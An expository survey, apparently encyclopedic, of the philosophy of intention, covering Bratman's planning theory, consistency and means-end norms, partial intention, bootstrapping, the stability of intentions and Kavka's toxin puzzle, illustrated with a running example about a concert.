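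Agglomeration has its own problem when someone has many intentions. Suppose Mara has twenty errands to do this month and is 95 per cent sure of managing each of them. If they are independent, her chance of managing all twenty is about 36 per cent, so she should expect to miss at least one. She then seems to believe that she will not carry out all her intentions, although her list is not foolish. In 2016 Simon Goldstein argued from cases like this that agglomeration is not a genuine norm. He modelled his argument on the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake. Bratman says only that intentions should be consistent "other things equal", which allows for exceptions. But almost everyone has a long to-do list, so this exception would be very common.

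None of the three demands applies to desires. Mara can want to play the violin well without wanting to practise, let alone intending to. Her desire to play well is at most a reason to practise, and her dislike of scales may outweigh it. Her conflicting desires on Monday did not have to be consistent or to combine into a single desire. She did not want to be in two places at once, and she was not required to want that.

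Bratman first defended these demands by arguing that people who meet them get more of what they want in the long run. Critics have questioned whether that is reason enough to meet them in every case.

### Two video games

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman uses plan consistency to argue that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He rejects what he calls the Simple View, on which Mara can go to the concert intentionally only if she intends to go. Searle accepts something close to the Simple View, and he thinks people reject it only because they overlook intentions in action. Bratman's argument does not depend on overlooking them, because it is about what a person intends while acting.

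Bratman starts with someone playing a difficult video game in which the player guides a missile to a target. The player doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilful and hits the target in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. Next, suppose he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hit target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit that one too.

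Finally, suppose the two games are linked, and the player knows it. He can hit either target but not both, and if he is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. Hitting either one earns a reward. He decides to play both games anyway, which seems sensible. If he had a 30 per cent chance at each target, for example, trying for both would raise his chance of a reward to about 50 per cent, less the small risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1, again intentionally. According to the Simple View, he intended to hit target 1, and by the same reasoning he intended to hit target 2. But he knew he could not hit both, so these intentions would violate plan consistency and make him irrational. Since the player is not irrational, Bratman concludes that the player had neither intention and that the Simple View is false.

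Bratman's player intentionally hits target 1. He steers each missile by watching its own target, and he stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit it. A defender of the Simple View might say that all he did intentionally was hit one of the two targets. That would be right if he had instead fired a single shot at two targets too close together to aim at separately.

Another possible reply is that the player has a good reason to break the rule, because having both intentions gives him the best chance of a reward. Bratman answers that the player only needs to try to hit each target. His intentions to try for target 1 and to try for target 2 are consistent, because he can make both attempts even though they cannot both succeed. On Bratman's view, someone who acts intentionally usually intends something, but it need not be the thing he intentionally does.

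### McCann's reply and a weaker rule

Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that Bratman needs too many states that resemble intentions. Anyone would say that the player aims his left-hand missile with the intention of hitting target 1. Bratman agrees, but he thinks "with the intention of" is ambiguous and here means only that the player "endeavours" to hit the target, guided by a desire to hit it. His account therefore includes guiding desires as well as intentions, and both steer a person's behaviour towards a goal. Anscombe wanted an account of what the different uses of "intention" have in common, but on Bratman's account someone can act with the intention of doing something he does not intend to do.

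A critic who wants to avoid this can identify intentions with guiding desires and keep the Simple View. The player then intends to hit each target, and plan consistency becomes a rule that people normally have reason to follow but can sometimes reasonably break. Núñez lists several arguments that lead philosophers toward this view. One is that trying to do something implies intending to do it. Another is that having a goal, in the sense of having settled on pursuing it, is the same as intending it.

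Núñez offers these philosophers a weaker rule that the player does not break. Under this rule, a person who intends one thing must not intend another if she believes that intending the second would keep her from doing the first. The player may intend to hit both targets, because he is not good enough at the game to think that intending to hit target 2 would make him hit it and so miss target 1. If target 2 were so easy that he was sure to hit it whenever he intended to, the rule would forbid him to intend both, because intending to hit target 2 would sabotage his attempt on target 1.

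The weaker rule also handles Mara's dinner. She believes that if she intended to go to the dinner she would go, and would miss the concert, so the rule forbids her to intend both. In ordinary planning, where people expect to do what they intend, it gives the same answers as Bratman's rule. The two rules differ when success is doubtful, and there Bratman's has one clear advantage, which is that someone who intends a thing in Bratman's sense can build further plans around doing it. The player cannot sensibly plan around hitting both target 1 and target 2. Both sides agree about what the player does and why it is reasonable, but they disagree about whether "intention" should mean whatever guides his hands or something he can also plan around, and the example alone cannot decide that.

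### Half-intending

Perhaps the player's attitude to each target is an intention, but a weaker kind than Mara's. Richard Holton developed this idea of partial intention in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008). In his main example, which Archer discusses in detail, you will lose your borrowing rights unless you return or renew some library books today. You could drop them off on your way home from the departmental seminar, but you are likely to cycle straight past the library, deep in thought. You could also renew them online, but the password is somewhere on your desk at home, and you would need to take your laptop home too. So you set off for the seminar with both the books and the laptop in your bag.

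You can rationally plan both to return the books and to renew them, even though you can't do both, but it would be irrational to have both plans and leave the laptop behind. A theory has to explain both facts, and Archer shows that this is difficult. If you fully intend to return the books and fully intend to renew them, your intentions are inconsistent. A single intention to return or renew them is consistent, but it gives you no need to pack the laptop, because returning the books would be enough. Archer argues that it doesn't help to combine an intention to return the books with an intention to renew them if you don't, because the conditional intention amounts to the same "return or renew" and still gives you no need to pack the laptop.

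Holton answers that you partially intend each. He defines an intention as partial if it aims at some end and the person also has an alternative intention with the same end. He thinks partial intentions don't have to be any more consistent with each other than partial beliefs do. Someone can be 45 per cent confident that it will rain and 55 per cent confident that it won't, although both can't be true. But a partial intention still requires you to take the means to carrying it out, so you have to pack both the books and the laptop.

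Archer replies that this definition only describes when a person has two competing plans. It doesn't explain what sort of state a partial intention is or why it should be exempt from consistency. He prefers to say that you intend to keep your borrowing rights, to try to return the books, and to try to renew them, which is Bratman's solution for the video games. Holton had already objected that this sounds wrong, because the library is not under siege, and if you got home with the books still in your bag, you would not even have tried to return them. Archer answers that forgetfulness is as much an obstacle as a siege, and that people can intend to try and then fail to try, just as they can fail to do anything else they intend.

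Archer's solution works only if intending to try requires people to take the necessary means. In his supporting example, Emma has 500 dollars and bids up to 350 dollars for a vase, then stops. It is natural to say that she has then stopped trying to buy it. In this sense, trying to do something means doing everything in your power that you believe is necessary for it. So you cannot be trying to return the books if you deliberately leave them in your office.

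Goldstein answers Archer's complaint about the definition. On his theory, intentions come in degrees, and a person partially intends something to the extent that she has the dispositions that go with fully intending it. This defines partial intention and also covers Mara's twenty errands, which don't involve backup plans. The drawback is that if most of Mara's intentions are partial, very few of them fully meet Bratman's demands. Archer's solution is simpler for the library books but works less well for the errands, because Mara has no doubts about her ability to collect her dry cleaning, and it would be strange to say that she only intends to try.

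### Two bombers

Side effects are also a problem for the Simple View. In another of Bratman's examples, a man intends to run a marathon and knows, and thinks about as he runs, that this will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom. Bratman is inclined to say that he wears them down intentionally, because he does it knowingly and it matters to him. But he does not intend to wear them down. He does not look for ways to do it, as he looks for a way to reach the track by nine o'clock, and he does not check during the race whether the soles are getting thinner.

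Bratman's 1987 book applies the same test to two examples from debates about the ethics of war. Two pilots both want to help their side win. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it to terrify the enemy into surrendering. The strategic bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. He has agonised over this and concluded that destroying the factory is worth it. Both pilots expect to kill children, and both go ahead. Many people think that only the terror bomber intends to kill them, but it is hard to say what the difference is.

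According to the planning theory, the difference lies in how each pilot thinks and acts. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including when they will be at school and what kind of bomb to use, while the strategic bomber does not. Suppose each is considering a troop movement that would help his side but would also alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. The terror bomber has to rule it out while he keeps his plan, because it would prevent him from killing the children. The strategic bomber can order the troop movement and still bomb the factory. If they learn mid-flight that the children have moved to another building, the terror bomber will change course to follow them, but the strategic bomber will keep flying towards the factory.

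The strategic bomber compared the whole outcome of bombing, including the children's deaths, with the whole outcome of not bombing, and he chose to bomb. Bratman recognizes that if the bomber chose the whole outcome, he may seem to intend all of it. Bratman replies that a person can weigh everything he expects to happen without planning to bring about each part of it. The bomber's decision does not lead him to look for ways of killing the children, or to avoid options that would save them.

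Jonathan Bennett raised a different difficulty about the terror bomber. His plan only requires the enemy to believe that the children are dead until it surrenders. If they came back to life afterwards, he would have lost nothing. So perhaps he does not intend their deaths either, only the appearance of them. But people often intend a means that they would gladly do without. Mara would be happy to get into the concert without paying, but she still intends to buy a ticket because she knows of no other way in. The terror bomber knows of no way to make the children seem dead except to kill them, so he plans to kill them.

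Bratman thinks that when people call an action intentional, they are partly concerned with responsibility, and that this is why it seems right to say that the runner wears down his sneakers intentionally. By the same reasoning, the strategic bomber kills the children intentionally, and he cannot excuse himself by pointing out that he never intended their deaths.

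## Why should anyone obey the demands of their own plans?

At ten to twelve on Thursday night, Mara still intends to go to the concert and knows that ticket sales close at midnight, but she does not intend to buy a ticket. Bratman would call her irrational. She might ask why that should bother her, since she would only miss a concert. Bratman rejected the obvious answer, that her decision to go gives her a reason to buy the ticket, and most philosophers who have written about plans since then agree with him.

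### A decision that justifies itself

Philosophers often picture reasons as weights. Suppose that Mara's reasons for going weigh 5 and her reasons for staying at home weigh 6. She ought to stay at home, but on Tuesday she decides to go. If deciding creates a new reason to go that weighs 2, her reasons for going now weigh 7, and she ought to go. Philosophers call it "bootstrapping" when a wrong choice becomes right in this way, just because someone made it. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* traces the discussion of bootstrapping to a 1981 article by Bratman.

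The result is worse when the decision is wicked. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a would-be murderer, who surely cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees, saying it is "not credible" that people create reasons to pursue an end merely by adopting it.

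Treating an intention as one more reason also makes it too weak. Suppose the reasons for staying at home weigh 9, and Mara's decision adds 2 to the reasons for going, which brings them to only 7. She still has most reason to stay at home and not buy a ticket. If her intention were just another reason, she could skip the ticket and go on intending to go without making a mistake, when in fact she should either buy the ticket or give up the concert. Changing the weight of decisions does not help, because more weight would let them justify more foolish acts and less would make them easier to ignore.

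Decisions might still create reasons when the other reasons are balanced. If the reasons for and against an act each weigh 5, the act was already reasonable, so an extra 2 from deciding on it does not make a foolish act reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention notes that Bratman's argument leaves room for reasons of this limited kind. Gilbert goes much further and holds that every decision gives a person sufficient reason to act on it, though she does not mean that the decision adds weight to one side.

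### A habit that pays

Bratman's first answer was that people who take the means to their ends and avoid double-booking themselves get more of what they want over the years. This is hard to deny as a claim about habits, but it doesn't obviously apply to every occasion. If Mara's reasons for going weigh 5 and her reasons for staying weigh 6, she will have a better evening if she fails to buy the ticket. It isn't clear why the long-run benefits of coherent planning should matter to her tonight.

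The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares Bratman's answer to a form of utilitarianism that judges acts by rules, and the rules by their results. The practice of keeping promises does a lot of good, although keeping a particular promise may do harm. John Rawls argued in 1955 that the reasons for having a practice carry over to the acts that fall under it. If the same is true of planning, Mara's bad decision gave her a reason to buy the ticket, which is bootstrapping again. If the reasons do not carry over, Bratman has only shown that it is good for her to have a habit that will sometimes make her act irrationally.

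In 1987 Bratman accepted something like the second option, and tried to make it less strange by distinguishing two perspectives. From the internal perspective, Mara takes her plan as given and asks what it requires. From the external perspective, she can also ask whether the plan was good. This distinction explains why buying the ticket can seem both sensible and foolish, but not which perspective she should take at ten to twelve. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) still gives practical reasons for being someone who plans, but looks for something more because those reasons cannot fully explain the force of the norms in a particular case.

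### Forbidding a combination

John Broome's answer relies on means-end coherence having wide scope, which means that it forbids a combination of attitudes. A norm with narrow scope would instead require anyone who has the end and the belief about the means to intend the means. If the murderer believes he can kill his victim only by getting hold of poison, the narrow norm requires him to intend to get some. The wide norm forbids him to keep his intention and his belief without intending to get the poison, so he can obey it by giving up the murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* explains that Broome and several others separated coherence from reasons to avoid bootstrapping. In Broome (2001), *Are Intentions Reasons*, an intention puts a person under a "normative requirement", which she must satisfy unless she repudiates the intention, and she needs no reason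 to repudiate it. The requirement is therefore strict, unlike a reason weighing 2, but it does not justify what she decided to do.

Critics object that the wide norm treats all the ways of obeying it as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing the means is necessary. Mara cannot reasonably take the third, because she has no evidence that she could get in without a ticket. But the norms on belief already rule it out, so the wide norm can leave all three open.

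A harder question is whether anyone has a reason to obey the wide norm. If nobody does, calling Mara irrational may be no more serious than telling her she has broken a rule of etiquette. If people do have a reason to be coherent, the murderer seems to have some reason to intend to get poison, because that would make him coherent. One reply is that he does have this reason, but much stronger reasons outweigh it, which is why mentioning it sounds so odd.

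Another reply is that a reason for doing something is not always a reason for every way of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example from Broome of someone who has a reason to relieve his hunger pangs. He could do that by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, but it is hard to believe that his hunger gives him any reason to kill himself. If it doesn't, a reason to be coherent may not give the murderer any reason to intend to get poison. The wide norm then avoids bootstrapping, but Broome's opponents can still ask what the reason to be coherent is.

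### Coherence from belief

Few people doubt that beliefs should be consistent, so if intentions involve beliefs, the norms for beliefs might explain the norms for plans. Philosophers call this idea cognitivism about practical rationality, and Gilbert Harman, Jay Wallace, Kieran Setiya and Jacob Ross have all defended versions of it. Of the demands on plans, consistency seems the easy one to explain this way. Someone who intends to fly to New York this afternoon, and also to San Francisco, believes that he will do both. If he knows that he can't, his beliefs contradict one another.

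For means-end coherence, Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, sets out the argument with a traveller who intends to go to New York this afternoon and thinks he will get there only if he intends to buy a plane ticket. He does not intend to buy one. If intending to go involves believing that he will go, he has these two beliefs:

1. I will travel to New York this afternoon.
2. I will get there only if I form the intention of buying a plane ticket.

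It follows that he intends to buy a plane ticket. A rational person accepts what obviously follows from his beliefs, so the traveller must either believe that he intends to buy a ticket or give up one of the two beliefs he started with. If he gives up the first, he no longer intends to go.

Bratman replied that the argument requires the traveller only to believe that he intends to buy a ticket, not to intend it, and he could believe this falsely. His beliefs would then fit together, but he would still have no intention of buying a ticket and no way of getting to New York. Setiya tries to solve this problem by arguing that being wrong about one's own intentions in a case like this is also irrational by the standards of belief. Bratman and Brunero both think the problem remains. Even if Setiya is right, his answer seems to criticise the traveller for the wrong thing, since the traveller's mistake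 is failing to plan how to get a ticket, and his ignorance of his own mind looks like a separate fault.

Cognitivists also have trouble with people who doubt that they will succeed. In one of Brunero's examples, a heavy log has fallen on a man's porch. He intends to lift it but has no idea whether he can. He believes that he will lift it only if he bends his knees, yet he does not intend to bend them. He is clearly incoherent, but the cognitivist's argument doesn't apply to him because he does not believe that he will lift the log. Harman would say that the man intends only to try. But the man knows that he can try without bending his knees, because he did so last time and failed. If he intends only to try, he has not left out anything he thinks he needs, so he is not incoherent after all.

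Archer's strict account of trying might help the cognitivist here, because it implies that a man who keeps his legs straight while believing he has to bend his knees to lift the log is not trying to lift it. But most people who watched him heave at it last time would say he tried. David Velleman suggests instead that "intend" has two senses, one for plans and one for goals, and that only plans involve believing that one will succeed. Brunero replies that the man would be just as incoherent if lifting the log were only his goal.

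Wallace thinks that people who intend to do something need only believe that they can do it. The incoherent traveller then believes that he can go to New York, that he can go only if he intends to buy a ticket, and that he does not intend to buy one. Wallace thinks these beliefs conflict. Brunero objects first that someone can intend to go shopping this evening without knowing whether the only mall in town is open, and so without believing that he can. He also doubts that the traveller's beliefs conflict. Suppose Hank is not going to Tennessee. It can still be true that he could go to Nashville, and that he couldn't go there without going to Tennessee. In the same way, the traveller can believe without contradiction that he could go to New York, that he couldn't go without intending to buy a ticket, and that he does not intend to buy one, because he could still form that intention.

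Brunero improves on Wallace's version but still concludes that cognitivism fails. Even if everyone with an incoherent plan also had incoherent beliefs, it would not follow that the beliefs explain what is wrong with the plan. One of his reasons is that cognitivism wrongly predicts which ways of resolving incoherence are rational. People should change their beliefs in response to evidence, but the traveller can reasonably give up his trip because the ticket costs too much, without treating the price as evidence about where he will be this afternoon.

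Velleman asks why intentions should have to be consistent at all if people can have them without believing that they will carry them out. Brunero answers with a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them, chosen at random, to market each day. A customer who knows this has up to an 80 per cent chance of being able to buy any one kind, so he could rationally believe of each kind that he will probably buy it. Yet if he said that he intended to buy all five, we would think him irrational. The fault can't lie in his beliefs about his chances, because those are consistent. His case differs from Mara's twenty errands because she might do them all, even though she will probably fail to do at least one, whereas he knows that he cannot buy all five fruits. Plans therefore seem to be subject to a norm of consistency that cognitivism cannot fully explain.

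### Where a person stands

Bratman's later answer appeals to self-governance, which means, roughly, directing one's own life instead of following whichever urge is strongest. This requires a position of one's own to act from. If Mara intends to go to both the dinner and the concert, knowing that they clash, she has no position on how to spend Friday evening. The same is true if she intends to go to the concert but refuses to buy the ticket she knows she needs. Bratman argues that planners can govern themselves only if their plans are consistent and coherent. He also thinks that self-governance is valuable in itself, so his argument can apply to this particular Thursday night as well as to a lifetime of planning.

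This fits the difference between intentions and desires better than his first answer did. Mara's conflicting desires on Monday did not stop her from governing herself, because she had not yet taken a position and could still take one by deciding. Once she has decided, her position depends on her intentions, so a conflict between them interferes more with her governing herself.

Bratman allows exceptions for some trivial cases, some tragic ones, and cases like Mara's long list of errands. But critics can ask why anyone must care about governing herself on every occasion, since nobody has to pursue everything valuable. Bratman agrees that a thing's value does not by itself put people under rational pressure to make it their end. He therefore argues separately that planners who are able to govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to want to. This looks like one more norm, which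 a critic can also ask him to justify. Bratman replies that he is asking people who already plan whether they would still accept these norms on reflection. He does not claim to have an argument that would make someone become a planner. Almost every adult plans, so this is a small restriction, but it means that he has defended the norms only to people who already follow them.

Bootstrapping may also return in a new form. Suppose the murderer is so obsessed that he cannot give up his plan or his belief that he needs poison. He can then be coherent only by intending to get some, so if he has a reason to govern himself, he seems to have a reason to intend this. Bratman could answer that a man who cannot give up an intention is not governing himself, whatever else he intends. This answer is plausible for an obsession, but less so for someone who cannot give up an end because she loves her children.

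### Only reasons

Sceptics think there is nothing for any of these answers to explain, because there are reasons for and against actions but no separate norms for plans. Bratman finds an early version of this challenge in McCann's 1991 article, and later ones in the work of Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny. Kolodny described the concern for coherence as a concern for "psychic tidiness", and it does seem strange to care about the neatness of one's own mind when deciding whether to go to a concert.

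Raz first explains why people have reasons to take means. If something is worth doing, and no stronger reason counts against it, people have a reason to follow some plan that would help them do it, even if doing it is not one of their ends. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, but she still has a reason to feed her two-year-old child, and therefore a reason to buy food. The murderer has no such reason to get poison, because killing his victim is not worth doing.

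Replying to critics in *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz repeats that having a goal does not provide a reason, but he allows that having a worthwhile goal can affect the reasons a person has. Suppose someone can see only one of two equally good films tonight. He has a reason to buy a ticket for either, but no reason to buy tickets for both. If he decides on the first film and buys a ticket, he then has a better reason to see that film. He ends up with a consistent plan without needing a norm of consistency.

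The sceptics still have to explain why Mara seems to be making a mistake on Thursday night, whatever her reasons are. *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility*, by Jonathan Way, describes an explanation they can give. Her mistake is intending to go if her reasons favour staying at home, and not intending to buy a ticket if they favour going strongly enough. A friend who knew nothing about her reasons could therefore tell that she had made one of these mistakes without knowing which, and might think that the combination itself was the mistake.

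This explanation works less well when both options are reasonable. If the reasons weigh 5 on each side, Mara may intend to go or decide not to, so neither attitude seems wrong on its own. A sceptic can rightly say that it is pointless to keep an intention she will not carry out. But carrying an umbrella she will not open is also pointless, and her state of mind at ten to twelve seems worse than that.

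The murderer poses a different problem for the sceptics. If he forgets to get the poison, everyone is better off, but he has still bungled his own plan. Raz accepts that he is irrational in the same way as someone who fails to take the means to a good end. One possible explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, is that coherence is a standard of proper functioning that gives nobody a reason to comply with it. A bomb's timer, for example, is a bad timer if it stops, even if we are glad that it stopped.

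Sceptics can also point out that the norm applies less often than it first appears to. A new doctoral student will have to submit some paperwork after finishing her dissertation, but she need not yet intend to submit it if she trusts that she will form the intention when the time comes. The entry notes that this suggests people may very rarely be incoherent in the way the norm forbids.

The norm may also have exceptions. Suppose you intend to arrive on time and believe you can do so only by stealing your neighbour's car, which you won't do. You also think there is a tiny chance you could make it by bicycle. It may be reasonable to keep your intention and start pedalling. A defender of the norm can reply that arriving on time is now only your goal. As with the video games, both sides then agree about what you should do, and their dispute is over what to call an intention. Núñez designed his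 weaker consistency rule to withstand sceptical examples of the same kind.

Sergio Tenenbaum, another critic of norms on plans, replaces them with a theory of rational action. As Brunero explains, the theory starts from what a person is intentionally doing, and it covers means that are sufficient for her end or contribute to it, as well as necessary ones. This is closer to how people pursue long projects. Someone writing a book may not need to work on any particular day, but she will not finish it if she never works. It is harder to see how the theory applies to Mara on Tuesday, when she has not done anything yet, unless deciding to go already counts as being on the way to the concert, as Michael Thompson thinks.

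### What wanting still lacks

Sceptics deny that intentions are subject to special norms that do not apply to desires. In Brunero's example, intending both to smoke and not to smoke seems worse than wanting both. Sceptics therefore have to explain this difference by what intentions lead people to do. Someone with conflicting intentions might buy cigarettes and then throw them away, whereas someone with conflicting desires may do nothing until she decides between them.

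The sceptics' arguments do not count against Bratman's description of how intentions work. Mara's decision would still stop her from weighing the dinner against the concert, start her thinking about tickets, and normally get her to the tram stop on Friday, even if she broke no rule when it failed to do so.

Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, also denies that the requirements of coherence are norms, but his view sharpens the difference between intention and desire. He thinks the requirements describe how intentions and beliefs operate. Under certain conditions, including having all the relevant attitudes in mind at once, a person who does not meet the requirements does not count as having the intention or belief. His evidence is that some reports of incoherent attitudes are unintelligible. Most ordinary incoherence would then come from failing to connect two thoughts, as when someone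 plans a trip and forgets that she needs a visa. One objection is that a person seems able to see exactly what her plan requires and still hesitate to do it, but she may then be starting to give up the plan.

Suppose Mara tells a friend that she intends to go to the concert, that she can go only if she buys a ticket in the next ten minutes, and that she is not going to buy one. On Lee's view, her friend should doubt that she intends to go. If she had said instead that she wanted to go, her friend would have understood her.

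## When should an agent keep an intention instead of reconsidering it?

Mara has decided to go to a concert on Friday. On Wednesday evening she hears that the support band has dropped out. The main band is still playing and she can still go, but the evening will be a little worse than she expected. Her intention is stable to the extent that she doesn't reconsider it or let it lapse before Friday.

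Desires don't need this kind of stability. If Mara only wanted to go, her wish could fade on Wednesday and come back on Friday without harm, because nobody would have arranged anything around it. Now that she has decided, other arrangements depend on her going, and if she reconsidered at every piece of news, she would have to keep revisiting those arrangements too.

Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what a person thinks desirable, which suggests that she should give up the intention as soon as her opinion changes. Bratman finds the comparison misleading. He thinks people can reasonably act on an intention even when they would reasonably have dropped it if they had reconsidered.

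### Not asking again

Mara may keep her intention without reconsidering it, reconsider and keep it, or reconsider and drop it. She gets to the concert in the first two cases, but she needs a different defence in each. If she has reconsidered, she can point to what she thinks now, but otherwise she is relying on what she thought on Tuesday, before she knew about the support band.

Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, gives two conditions for reconsidering an intention: the person lets options that her plan had ruled out count as possibilities again, and she deliberates about whether to take one instead. Mara can therefore think wistfully about the dinner without reconsidering, as long as she doesn't treat it as something she might do. She could also lose her intention without reconsidering it, for instance by forgetting.

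If the hall burned down, she would have to reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend to do what she believes she can't. Hearing that the band has been playing unusually well would give her no reason to reconsider. The loss of the support band falls between these cases. Bratman calls news of this sort a "prima facie trigger", which means that it gives her some reason to reconsider but does not oblige her to.

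### What a second look costs

Reconsidering an intention takes time and can disrupt other plans. Let c stand for these losses, p for the probability that circumstances have changed enough for reconsidering to lead to a better plan, and g for how much better that plan would be. The average gain from reconsidering is p × g, so it is worthwhile only when p × g is greater than c.

Suppose Mara would lose 2 units of whatever she cares about by reconsidering, and would gain 10 from a better plan. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the missing support band makes some other evening better, reconsidering gains her 1 on average (0.1 × 10) but loses her 2, so she should keep her intention. If she heard that the main singer had lost his voice, the chance might be 50 per cent. Reconsidering would then gain her 5 on average, so she should reconsider.

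Now suppose that reconsidering would certainly lead her to a better evening, but better by only 1, and that the effort of reconsidering would still lose her 2. Bratman describes this as a case in which she would change her mind if she reconsidered, but reconsidering is not worth it. She can reasonably go to the concert, although she would reasonably have chosen something else if she had been deciding for the first time on Wednesday. Tuesday's decision has made it wasteful to go through her reasons again, but it has added no weight to her reasons for going, so this is not bootstrapping.

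Dropping the plan tends to become more disruptive as Friday approaches, because Mara keeps fitting other plans around the concert. Makowski also describes a "snowball effect", in which acting on an intention changes the world in ways that make it more sensible to continue. Once Mara has paid for her ticket, staying at home no longer saves her that money, so she has less reason to choose a quiet evening than she did on Tuesday.

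### Habits instead of sums

Applying this rule every time she hears some news would save Mara little work. To estimate p and g, she has to ask what else she might do on Friday and how much better it would be, which is most of the work of reconsidering. Suppose that in a year she gets 100 pieces of news that might affect her plans, and that reconsidering would gain her 10 in each of 5 cases. She loses 2 each time she reconsiders and 1.5 each time she works out whether to reconsider.

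| What Mara does | Cost | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiders every time | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| Does the sum every time and reconsiders only in the right 5 cases | 160 | 50 | −110 |
| Never reconsiders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconsiders when something strikes her as important, which happens 8 times and includes 4 of the right cases | 16 | 40 | +24 |

Even if she never miscalculates, she does worse than someone who never reconsiders anything. The habit in the last row leaves her best off, even though it makes her reconsider four times for nothing and miss one good change of plan.

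Bratman points out that people mostly do rely on such habits. They notice some changes and ignore others, and they seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate. He therefore assesses stability in two tiers. He first judges habits of reconsideration by how well they serve a person in the long run, and they need only be good enough, not the best possible. He then judges a particular failure to reconsider by whether it came from a reasonable habit. If Mara had good reason to form her intention on Tuesday, and a reasonable habit has kept her from reconsidering it since, it is reasonable for her to go on Friday, even if this turns out to be the one time in the year when reconsidering would have been better.

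The long-run results of a habit include its effects on other people. Mara's friends are more willing to make plans with her if they know that she seldom cancels. She also benefits from knowing this about herself. Someone starting to write a book gives up many evenings before she has anything to show for them, and she can justify this more easily if she knows that she won't abandon the book at the first difficulty. These benefits favour firmer habits than the saving in thought would alone.

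One reply to Bratman treats stability as a by-product of scheduling, a simpler source than habits. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to deal with some questions before others, so Mara's plan for Friday stays as it is while she is busy at work. This explains why intentions persist while nobody is attending to them. But some schedules are better than others, and deciding how often to return to a question still requires comparing the results of different schedules, as Bratman does with habits.

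### Rule worship

Bratman's two tiers resemble rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules. J. J. C. Smart objected to that theory with the case of a man on a desert island who makes a promise to someone dying there, and later finds that breaking it would have the best consequences. Under rule utilitarianism, he should keep it anyway. But if good consequences are the only point of the rule about promises, it is hard to see why he should follow it when he knows that it will do harm this time. Smart called following the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship".

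Mara might face the same problem. On Friday afternoon she learns that an old friend is in town for one night only. It is obvious to her that seeing him would be better, even allowing for the trouble of changing her plans. But suppose she normally ignores invitations this late, out of habit. She has this habit only because it usually serves her well, so it would be odd to follow it when she can see that it will serve her badly.

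Bratman agrees that someone should not follow a habit with good long-run results when she can see that it is leading her wrong. His theory would require this without a restriction, so he adds one. When it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worth it, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she has to reconsider, whatever her habits are. Her habits settle only the cases that are not obvious.

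Bratman thinks it would usually be right to build an exception for obvious cases into the habit itself, but he can't be sure that a habit with the exception always has better results than one without it. He therefore rests the restriction on what a reflective person can accept. Mara has to be able to endorse both her reason for having the habit and her reason for what she does this evening, and these conflict on the unrestricted version. Someone designing a machine doesn't need to worry about this conflict, and Bratman conjectures that the unrestricted version may suit that purpose.

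He took Edward McClennen to hold the unrestricted version for people as well. DeHelian and McClennen replied that McClennen had defended a different view, which also reduces Smart's problem and which Bratman could adopt without changing his account of plans. On this view, which McClennen calls "resolute choice", a person should, roughly, carry out a plan if it was the best one available when she made it and nothing unforeseen has happened. She is not following a general rule against the merits of her own case, since she chose the plan on those merits. But she may still reach a point where it would plainly be better for her to stop.

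### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka invented the best-known example of such a point in 1983. *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes the original version. A billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You do not have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink it.

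Suppose you would pay 5,000 dollars to avoid the illness. If you intend to drink and then do, you end up 995,000 dollars ahead. If you never form the intention, you get nothing. It would be best to intend at midnight to drink and then change your mind, which would bring you the full million. But you cannot plan to do that, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. You also know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon, whether or not you have the money, drinking will only make you ill. If you are rational, you therefore expect not to drink, so it seems that you cannot form the intention or get the money.

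Making the billionaire less perceptive does little to solve the puzzle. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces his perfect knowledge with a lie detector and gives 70 to 80 per cent as the current estimate of such tests' accuracy. At 80 per cent, someone who sincerely says she intends to drink would receive 800,000 dollars on average, before accounting for the illness, while a liar would receive 200,000. Sincerity would still be worth a great deal to anyone who could manage it. Wapner considers the best course in his model irrational and concludes that the model is useless to a rational player.

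David Gauthier's view implies that you should form the intention and then drink. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff 2002) quotes his test, that it is rational to keep a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking passes because it leaves you 995,000 dollars better off than someone who never formed the intention. Gauthier does not tell people to carry out every plan. If you threaten to sue a neighbour over a cheap fence and he ignores you, suing might leave you worse off than if you had never threatened him, in which case you should drop the threat.

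Bratman compares only the options you still have in the afternoon. Drinking then would be as bad for you as losing 5,000 dollars, and not drinking would do you no harm, so you should not drink. Because you can foresee this, you cannot rationally form the intention to drink. McClennen objects that Bratman himself defends habits by the benefits of coordination, and here your present self and tomorrow's self would gain a million dollars by coordinating. Bratman replies that in the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking is silly, and his restricted theory does not apply to obvious cases.

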